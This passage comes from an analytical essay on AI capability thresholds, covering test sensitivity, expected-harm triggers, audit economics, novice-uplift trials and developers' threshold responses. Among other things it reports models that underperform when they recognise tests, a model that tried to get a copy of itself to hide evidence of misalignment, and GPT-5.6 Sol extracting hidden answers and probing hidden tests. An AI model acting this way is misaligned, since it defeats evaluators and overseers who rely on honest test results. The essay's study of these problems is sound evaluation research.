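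Running the same tests more often only shortens the wait to detect a crossing. Bova and colleagues assume that a test that missed an ability once will miss it again, so only tests that the AI model has newly become able to pass add information. Even with daily testing, an AI model one unit past the threshold would go undetected 61% of the time.

### How the assumptions of the detection model hold up

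The formula multiplies the chances of a miss in each slice, which assumes that misses are independent. This assumption is the most likely to make the results too optimistic, because a poor prompt or an AI model that held back when it recognised the test would affect the whole suite. If there is a 20% chance of such a general failure, the detection rate at six units drops from 95% to 76%, and no margin can raise it above 80%. Experiments have found failures of this sort, so evaluators need good elicitation even with a wide margin.

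In the model, an AI system always fails every test above its true level, so there are also no false alarms. A low alert threshold therefore appears to have no downside. In practice, an estimate based on the highest level that any test detects is very sensitive to false positives. If a developer ran 100 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 63%. Adding more tests raises the chance of catching a real crossing, but also the chance of a false alarm.

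Treating danger as a single scale is reasonable within one narrow field, where tests can run from easy to hard. It is much less reasonable across fields, or where an AI model is dangerous because it combines several moderate abilities. Even within cybersecurity, attack skills do not always advance together. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks on known flaws. Its advantage in finding new flaws was less clear.

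Nobody has yet measured r for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues tried to relate their model to published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, but concluded that they could not infer the sensitivity from the results. A company therefore cannot put the figure of six units in its safety framework. The useful result is that the margin has to double if sensitivity halves.

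### A threshold based on expected harm

The detection model takes the threshold as given. Anterola and colleagues try to work out where it should be. They multiply attempts by success rate and harm to estimate how much harm a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview would add each year along ten routes of attack. One route is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals take over a network and demand money.

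Before AI, they put this at 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success:

50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion.

They then assume that a publicly available AI model would add 10% more attempts, and that these would succeed 60% of the time:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten runs. Most of the other numbers are the researchers' own estimates, which they chose so that the ten routes add up to a published figure of $500 billion for yearly cybercrime damage. That figure has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

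The next step is to multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model.

| Release | Factor for this route | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $24 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $12 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion |
| Access for vetted customers only | 0.009 | $108 million |

If the limit were $1 billion a year, only vetted access would be acceptable. Anterola and colleagues take this figure from SB 53, but the law uses it for the damage from a single incident, so it is only a rough reference. Their release factors are not based on measurements. The factor of 0.009 for vetted access assumes that vetting keeps out nearly all of the gangs that carry out such attacks, which only an audit could confirm.

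The $12 billion estimate is also uncertain. The same paper has a second estimate of the success rate, calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack. This rate is 8.4% instead of 60%, which reduces the added harm to $1.7 billion. However, the $12 billion covers only new attackers using the AI model. If existing gangs also used it and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, that would add another 50,000 × 0.1 × $4 million = $20 billion, for a total of $32 billion. The estimate for one route can therefore vary almost twentyfold with the same assumed number of attacks and damage per attack.

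A bigger problem with using the total as a trigger is that it would not separate a model that can take over a network from its predecessors. Over all ten routes, the estimate for Mythos Preview with public access is $67.9 billion. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, it is still $49.9 billion, about fifty times the reference limit. Most of this comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware, where even a fairly weak model is assumed to help. The calculation also ignores the help that AI gives defenders, which is probably greatest against these attacks. On these numbers, a $1 billion trigger would have fired well before any model could take over a network.

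Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger based on the test itself. Stronger safeguards would be required once a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of runs chosen in advance. No model had done this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in two of ten runs. An outside tester could repeat the test, which is an advantage over most of the companies' own thresholds.

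The statistical rule needs more work. It fires when the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. This is supposed to prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule, but with the Clopper–Pearson interval that the paper specifies, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. The rule can also miss a real ability. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs, and it would take 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The fixed token budget can also make the test underestimate what an attacker could achieve, because models do better with more tokens and an attacker can use more than the tester did.

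### Why the method gives no number for biology

For biological weapons, there is no data to put into the same equation. The number of sophisticated attacks attempted in modern times is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can make careful guesses, but no record exists to correct them, whereas a bad estimate for cybercrime would eventually conflict with insurance claims and police records.

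Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. AI helps most with the stages that depend on information. Several other stages depend on materials and practical skill, and they argue that these stages limit the overall chance of success.

This is true of the absolute probability, but less reassuring about the proportional increase. In a product, doubling any one factor doubles the total, even if the other factors are tiny. The increase is limited because a probability cannot go above 1. If a would-be attacker already had an 80% chance of getting through the planning stage, a perfect adviser could raise the total by only a quarter. How much AI adds therefore depends on how difficult the information stages were without it, and there is little evidence on that.

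The paper's preferred trigger would fire if experts' estimates for each stage, combined with their uncertainty, implied that a model could multiply the chance of a successful attack by more than a set factor, such as two. The increase would have to come from the practical stages, since models already do very well on written questions about planning. The necessary estimates do not exist, so a company that gives a numerical threshold for biology today is relying on a judgement that no published method can reproduce.

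### A trigger based on the speed of progress

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues use the rate of progress instead. Their trigger fires if a company's models improve at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If model n has the score Cₙ and came out on date tₙ, the rate of progress is

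rₙ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) / (tₙ − tₙ₋₁),

and the trigger compares this with a baseline rate r₀ from an earlier, fixed period. The period has to be fixed, because a moving baseline would rise along with the acceleration it was supposed to reveal. If two models come out less than three months apart, the comparison goes back to an earlier one.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI, which applies it over "several months". Anthropic's April 2026 policy uses twice the expected progress in a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to one extra year of progress. Five times the normal rate for a quarter of a year gives (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1, and double the rate for a full year gives (2 − 1) × 1 = 1.

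The paper applies the trigger to Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the model scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when it came out 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline, from two Claude models of 2024 and early 2025, is 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as the baseline. The trigger did not fire, because that would have taken a score of about 175.

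A factor of 2.7 over four and a half months still amounts to about 0.6 years of extra progress, more than half the amount needed to reach both companies' thresholds. The rate was also above the doubling in Anthropic's text, although Anthropic also requires that automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. How close the trigger seems depends on which comparison one makes.

Like OpenAI's Critical level, this trigger lags behind events. By the time the rate reaches five, the company already has a better research assistant than the one that helped produce the acceleration. The index also cannot show whether the faster progress came from automated research or a larger chip budget. Anterola and colleagues argue that safeguards may be justified in either case, because all the other risks arrive sooner too. A company could also keep its measured rate down by delaying a release, since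 the calculation uses public dates when the internal ones are secret.

### When it pays to ignore a trigger

Suppose that the tests work and the threshold is in the right place. The developer may still do better by breaking the rule. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trace the standard way of thinking about this to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who treated an offence as a calculation of gains and expected penalties. On this view a developer obeys if

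gain from the breach < chance of detection × (fine + other losses).

Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, gives a more precise version. An inspector audits with probability p, and an audit finds an existing violation with probability d. A firm that breaks the rule gains g if the inspector does not find out. If the inspector does, the firm gets nothing from the breach and loses f. The firm then obeys when the audit rate is above

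p\* = g / [d × (g + f)].

Suppose a developer can gain $100 million by releasing a model a month early, before the required safeguards are ready. The inspector audits half of all releases, using capability tests with r = 0.5. If the model is one unit past the threshold, an audit has a 39% chance (d) of detecting the crossing, so the developer has about a 20% chance of being caught. To deter the early release, the developer's total loss if caught must be at least $508 million, made up of the $100 million gain and $408 million in penalties. If the model is two units past the threshold, d rises to 63% and the required penalties fall to $216 million. Better tests also raise d, so they can replace part of the penalties.

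A fine smaller than the gain from a breach cannot by itself deter a developer that gets to keep the gain, even when detection is certain. SB 53, for example, caps its fine at $1 million per violation, so only other losses could deter a breach worth $100 million, such as lawsuits, lost customers, staff resignations or a ban on further sales. In Lukyanov's model, detection permanently ends the firm's business with the regulator, and that loss alone may be enough to make a firm with a valuable future obey.

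Triggers are also difficult to enforce because the developer produces much of the evidence itself, which these models leave out. Suppose that crossing a threshold obliges a developer to spend $100 million on safeguards, and that its model is one unit past the threshold. Doubling the sensitivity of the tests from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of detecting the crossing from 39% to 63%, which adds about $24 million to the developer's expected costs, on top of the price of the tests. A penalty for ignoring a known crossing does nothing to reduce this incentive to use weaker tests, and may even strengthen it. To remove the incentive, the law would have to require good tests whether or not they find anything, or let somebody else run them.

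### Higher fines and fewer inspections

So far the audit rate has been fixed. If the inspector can also choose whether to audit, this is what economists call an inspection game. When firms always obey, audits are a waste of money and the inspector would rather stop. Once the inspector stops, firms gain by breaking the rule, which makes auditing worthwhile again. The game therefore has no stable outcome in which each side always does the same thing. In equilibrium both sides randomize, each choosing its odds so that the other has no reason to prefer either option.

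The firm is indifferent at the audit rate p\* given above. Suppose an audit costs the inspector c, an undetected violation costs it ℓ, and finding one brings a reward r (nothing to do with the sensitivity of tests). The inspector is indifferent when the share of firms in breach is

a\* = c / [d × (r + ℓ)].

The fine f does not appear in this formula. Suppose the gain is $100 million, d = 0.8, an audit costs $2 million, each undetected violation causes a loss of $50 million, and there is no reward. With a fine of $100 million, the inspector audits 62.5% of the time and 5% of firms break the rule. With a fine of $300 million, the audit rate falls to about 31%, which saves the inspector money, but 5% of firms still break the rule. Halving the cost of an audit, however, would halve the share of violations to 2.5%.

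Agarwal and colleagues derive the same pattern for AI training in which one model answers questions and a second decides whether to check the answers. In equilibrium, a harsher penalty for bad answers reduces checking, while the share of good answers depends only on what the checker gains and loses. They also find that the two models generally don't settle into this equilibrium, so the researchers keep adjusting the rewards during training.

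Laboratory experiments provide evidence against the prediction about fines. When people play the inspection game, heavier punishment can lead inspectors to check less, as the theory predicts, and still lead the other players to break the rule less often, which the theory does not predict. The theory assumes that each side works out how the other will respond, and a company with a legal department may do this better than a participant in an experiment. The evidence therefore does not settle how an AI developer would react, but it does count against treating higher fines as useless.

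The prediction also depends on the inspector being free to audit less when the fine rises. If a law fixes the audit rate, for instance by requiring an outside audit of every frontier model, the game turns back into Becker's calculation and a higher fine reduces violations. A higher fine also reduces violations to some extent if the inspector keeps the fines, because r then rises with f. For a regulator with few staff and discretion over whom to audit, however, the result is a reason to spend on making audits cheaper and better before asking for larger penalties.

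### What firms learn when no audit comes

A developer usually doesn't know how capable its inspector is. In Lukyanov's model, an inspector is either functioning and chooses how hard to try, or constrained and can audit only at a low, fixed rate. The firm can't tell directly which type it faces, but it sees whether an audit happens. A constrained inspector audits less often than even a functioning one that makes little effort, so each period without an audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector is constrained.

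For example, suppose a constrained inspector audits 10% of the time and a functioning one 60%, and the firm initially believes there is a 20% chance that its inspector is constrained. The firm then expects an audit with 50% probability. Each missed audit multiplies the odds that the inspector is constrained by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25.

| Missed audits in a row | Belief that the inspector is constrained | Expected chance of an audit |
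|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 36% | 42% |
| 2 | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | 74% | 23% |

With the $300 million fine from the previous example, the firm obeys only if it expects an audit rate of at least 31%. After the third missed audit, its expectation falls below that level, even though the inspector may have been working as hard as it can and just been unlucky. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap, because at that point more effort by the inspector does not restore deterrence.

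A single audit can reverse much of this, even if it finds nothing. It divides the odds that the inspector is constrained by six, and in the example it brings the expected audit rate back up from 23% to 44%. A regulator therefore has a reason to tell firms about every audit, including those that find nothing. The model also supports protecting a minimum level of capacity. Of two inspectorates with the same average audit rate, the one with the higher guaranteed minimum deters firms for longer during a quiet period.

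The table counts only the gain from a single breach. In the full model, a firm also has future business to lose, so it breaks the rule only after a longer run of missed audits. For a very patient firm, the run that Lukyanov's proof requires can be extremely long. The proof shows that a long enough run leads to violation, but not that such a run will occur. It also allows for firms that always comply, whatever the inspector does.

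These compliance models all assume that both sides know the payoffs. An AI developer can estimate what a month's delay would cost in sales, but perhaps not the value of reaching an important capability before a rival. If its managers believe that being first decides the company's future, g could be larger than any fine a court would impose. They may also fear a disaster regardless of any penalty, which would lower g. An outsider can't observe these beliefs and fears, and so can't calculate the p\* needed for compliance.

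## Experiments on whether tests show what a model can do

Recent experiments show how much a test result can change while the AI model stays the same, but they don't provide the estimate of test sensitivity that Bova and colleagues' detection model requires.

### How hard the testers try

METR showed in 2024 that differences in elicitation mattered much more than switching model versions on certain tasks, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI.

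Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Last year's model might score 65% with tools that the testers had refined for months. This year's better model might score only 50% because the testers had only a week with it. The developer would then have to strengthen safeguards for the weaker model but not for the more capable one.

A fixed threshold therefore needs a stated level of effort from testers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets that level at what a motivated bad actor would do to improve the model. The paper acknowledges that testers can always find some further improvement, so there is no clear point at which to stop. They could try harder than any attacker would, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort.

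Companies' written commitments have the same gap. Stelling and colleagues gave 75 percent to a framework that ties the testers' effort to the resources of likely attackers and lists techniques such as fine-tuning. The framework doesn't specify what those resources are assumed to be or how much computing power the fine-tuning should use, so two careful teams could follow it and get different scores.

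What a model can do alone also differs from what people can do with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer with the help of large language models (LLMs). The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A threshold defined as help to novices should arguably count only the help novices actually get. But users learn, and other companies build easier tools, so a released model can become more dangerous even if the model itself doesn't change.

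### Tests that the model recognises

Apollo Research and OpenAI found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Models can underperform when they recognise a test, so such a rise could keep a score low while the underlying ability grows.

In the worst case, a model that can solve 60% of the tasks would fail every task it recognises as a test. It would then score about 59% at the start of such a run and 48% at the end, so a trigger set at 50% would fire only for the early version. The real effect may be far smaller, since a model can recognise a test and still do its best. However, researchers miss any recognition that leaves no trace in the model's reasoning or behaviour.

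METR (2026) still observed substantial reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, although it did not report how often this occurred. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such overt misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice something worse. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

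A drop in measured evaluation awareness would be just as ambiguous, because models might be recognising fewer tests or might have stopped mentioning in their reasoning that they recognise them. METR argues that testers cannot settle this kind of question in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Three results from the same runs

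Bengio and colleagues report that models also exploit loopholes in tests more often than they used to. Such cheating made METR's main result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an estimate of its 50% time horizon, almost impossible to interpret. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

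METR normally marks a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated the results with these attempts counted as successes and with them left out. The last three columns of the table apply three invented thresholds to the results.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Over 8 hours? | Over 40 hours? | Over 100 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes | No | No |
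| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a rule required safeguards at 40 hours, one working week, whether the model triggered it would depend on a scoring decision that most rules don't mention. It would also depend on whether the rule used the estimate or one end of the interval. If the lower end had to be above 40 hours, to avoid false alarms, the model would be under the threshold even with the cheating left out.

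Each way of scoring these attempts has a flaw. A model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. For a cyber threshold, breaking into the scoring system might itself be evidence of the dangerous ability.

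METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This is reasonable evidence, though outsiders can't check all of it. METR says that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

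### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best-known company thresholds for biological weapons concern how much a model helps a person, so the most direct test is an experiment with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory experiment of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together stand in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless.

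Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They had to find out which procedures to use and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

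The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes in the first group would have given it the higher rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and with so few successes the trial could detect only a very large effect. They calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of showing it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

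Other results favoured the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% and 62.5%, P = 0.025). A threshold defined as "a significant improvement on any task" would therefore be met or not depending on how the analysts treated people who dropped out. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's summary of the trial it ran, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the results as a positive trend.

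### What an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 can decide

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose the capability threshold is a doubling of a novice's chance of success, the factor that Anterola and colleagues gave as an example for biology. The estimate is below 2, but the interval includes both a reduction of about a quarter in novices' chance of success and an increase well above the threshold. This is not enough evidence for a developer that wants proof of a crossing before it acts, or for one that wants proof of safety before it relaxes its precautions. It would be accurate to report that the trial "found no significant uplift", but that would not show that the model was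 below the threshold.

The same interval can be compared with a higher threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Hong and colleagues' result is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave novices less than a fivefold uplift on these tasks.

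The results leave it uncertain whether an absolute threshold, such as Karnofsky's 10% chance of success, has been met. Four of 77 people succeeded, and the exact 95% interval for the success rate, about 1% to 13%, includes 10%. These figures cover only simplified tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would also have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and release the weapon, but could take longer than eight weeks.

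Most of the trial ran on models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. So the result can't show whether a model released at the end of 2026 is below a threshold.

### Poor advice or clumsy hands

Whether the result carries over to newer models depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked skills that people learn only by practice, improved written advice might not help much. If the models gave them bad advice, newer models could change the outcome quickly.

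Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) investigated this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* for SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations that study biological risk. They re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from one task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them together. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who ordered materials had ordered the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which seemed to show that the practical work was the main obstacle.

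But many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% calculated from the original count. People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the 41% might not apply to everyone. If it did, giving all 60 people correct advice would have produced about 25 successes instead of 12.

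Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Their finding concerns the quality of the advice, and nobody has yet repeated the full trial with the newer models. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped with troubleshooting. People in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that some of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching.

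### Written tasks give a different answer

Zhang and colleagues measured how much largely the same generation of models helped novices, but only on tasks done on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices had much longer for some tasks.

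This interval starts just above the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval. If a threshold required only that a model "double a novice's performance", the models of mid-2025 would have crossed it on computer-based tasks, but the laboratory trial could not show whether they had crossed it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly, because written questions and laboratory work measure different things. It recommends reporting results separately for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from mistakes, and for users with different levels of expertise. Results for novices may also be a poor guide to what an organised group could do with the same model.

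A larger and newer trial shows that a test's result can depend heavily on how its criterion is worded. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon or Nemesys Insights, and they tested an unreleased model. One group of participants used the model from the start, one had only the internet, and one planned with the internet and then revised their plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

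One criterion required the model to teach as well as an experienced teacher with a doctorate in at least 10% of the cases that experts rated. The model met it in all four fields, with shares from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. Another criterion, "material uplift", required access to the model to improve a grade significantly, by at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The model met this only in the radiological field. The two criteria could sound equally strict in a safety framework, but on this evidence the teaching criterion would require safeguards in all four fields and the uplift criterion in only one.

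The uplift criterion is harder to meet by accident, which reduces false alarms, but it can also miss real help. Each group had only about 45 people per field, so a difference that isn't significant could still be larger than the 10% limit. A model that is very useful for improving a plan but not for starting one would not meet the criterion, even though an attacker needs only one of these kinds of help. The expert grades are also predictions, since nobody carried out the plans.

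A trial's result also depends on what the comparison group may use. In a trial for Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), novices used either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. This comparison measures how much Beam adds to what is already available, so it would show no difference if the two models were equally dangerous. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

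### When almost every model passes

Companies rely on these expensive trials partly because the cheap tests can no longer rule out danger. When models scored below experts on written biology questions, a developer could cite the low score as evidence against danger. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Evaluators call a test saturated when every new model passes it. Developers learn very little from such a test, because a pass is little evidence of danger.

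Statistics from educational testing show how the information disappears. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, which places the ability of a model, θ, and the difficulty of a question, b, on the same scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

On a test of 100 equally difficult questions, a model whose ability matches the difficulty gets about 50 right, and a model one unit better gets about 73. Chance moves each score by about five questions, so the test separates the two models easily. If the models are instead four and five units above the difficulty, they get about 98 and 99. The gap in ability is the same, but chance can easily hide a difference of one question.

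Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a harder set still does. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. A trigger based on the overall score could miss these gains. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions, on which models score 98%, and 20 hard ones. If a new model gets 60% of the hard questions right and its predecessor got 10%, the overall score rises only from about 80% to 90%. A trigger based on the hard questions alone would register a sixfold increase.

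Models also come to score near the maximum on new hard questions, often within months. If a developer keeps the old test and threshold, every model crosses the threshold, and the developer has to decide by other means which models need stronger safeguards.

### Settling the threshold before the test

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) set three requirements for a capability threshold that will guide decisions. Evaluators must be able to measure it without too much difficulty, there must be reason to think that a model above it makes a particular kind of attack more likely, and experts who see the results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it. Gekker and colleagues want any argument about the threshold to happen while the test is being designed, because disputes do far more damage once the results are in. Gupta and colleagues also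 want criteria fixed before data collection, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the outcome.

It is hard to make a test match the threat. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a model that has to find and exploit a software flaw. If the flaw was in its training data, the model may reproduce a memorized solution. If not, it may look the flaw up online, and then the test measures only whether it can exploit a known flaw. Turning off internet access prevents this, but real attackers have internet access. Evaluators have to decide which of these abilities the threshold is about before they can choose a setup.

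A METR researcher who helped run Hong and colleagues' trial proposed in February that researchers run laboratory trials in biology about every six months to check what the quicker tests mean, while developers keep using the quick tests for each release (METR, 2026). Companies launched four new frontier models during Hong and colleagues' trial, so a trial for every release would be impractical. Finding people who can run such trials is harder than paying for them. This one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one of the leading written biology benchmarks.

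A trial can still take many weeks, and safeguards may take months to build. METR therefore advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about which results would require them. The scheme also assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards on a model already in use. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so a trial that finished six months later would come too late.

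## What developers did when models reached thresholds

Developers have usually acted without waiting for a trial to prove that a model crossed a threshold. In most cases up to August 2026, they announced that they could not rule out that a model had crossed one, applied stronger safeguards as a precaution and released the model. Since September 2026, OpenAI has instead stated that several of its models meet its highest threshold for cyberattack, and it has released those models too.

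The table lists the main cases from system cards (developers' reports on a model's tests) and company statements. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse.

| Model | Date | Threshold | Evidence | Precautionary? | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | March 2025 | Google's early-warning alert for cyberattack | Cyber tests | No | Faster work on safeguards | None announced |
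| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic's weapons threshold | Tests of help with biological weapons | Yes | Protection against jailbreaks and theft of the weights | None announced |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI's High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence of a crossing | Yes | Biological safeguards | None announced |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | OpenAI's High, cyber | Company tests and three outside testers | "Treated as" High | Safeguards for High models | None announced |
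| Astra | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's Critical, cyber | Company tests and expert assessments | Yes | Stricter controls | Some work paused for weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's Critical, cyber | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | No | Restricted access to cyber abilities | Released 27 days after the first warning |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September 2026 | No published threshold | Company tests of behaviour | Does not apply | Held back | Successor released about seven weeks later |
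| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 2026 | OpenAI's Critical, cyber | Company assessment | No | GPT-6 Astra's protections | None announced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | OpenAI's Critical, cyber | New flaws in Firefox and Linux | No | Vetted customers only | None announced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | OpenAI's Critical, cyber; High, self-improvement | Company and outside tests | No | More refusals, closer monitoring | None announced |

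### Precaution in 2025

Google's case is the only one in the table that involves an alert threshold. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning threshold for cyberattack. Google thought that a revised version might reach the capability threshold within a few months, so it accelerated its work on safeguards. The alert worked as intended, but it may have given only a few months' warning, whereas the laboratory trial with 153 novices took more than a year.

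Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stronger set of protections. The system card reported a substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, but had not established that it was. The decision shows that Anthropic's tests no longer gave it enough assurance, which could be true of a dangerous model or of a harmless one with high test scores. Newman and colleagues therefore go further than a precautionary classification can support when they call safeguards of this kind "an implicit admission that the risks are real".

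Two months later, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. OpenAI had already outlined the safeguards in June 2025, when it saw its models approaching the threshold.

OpenAI prepared similarly for cyberattack risks. In December 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that the company was assuming its new models could reach the High level in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The model's release led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

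Precaution is fairly easy when the safeguards already exist, because the company avoids an argument over the evidence and can still release on time. Later models can use the same safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* extends the High treatment in both cyber and biology to the Instant line for the first time. But once a company treats nearly every new model as High, the label no longer shows which models are more dangerous.

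Anthropic has split its threshold for chemical and biological weapons in two. It judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had crossed the lower threshold, CB-1, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. The judgement about CB-2 is harder to support because it depends on the model lacking an ability. A company that takes precautions at the lower level may still have to make this harder judgement about the higher one.

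### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two companies had models with similar hacking ability, but only one company had a threshold for it. The best public evidence of that ability comes from The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI also has 95 narrower tasks in four tiers of difficulty.

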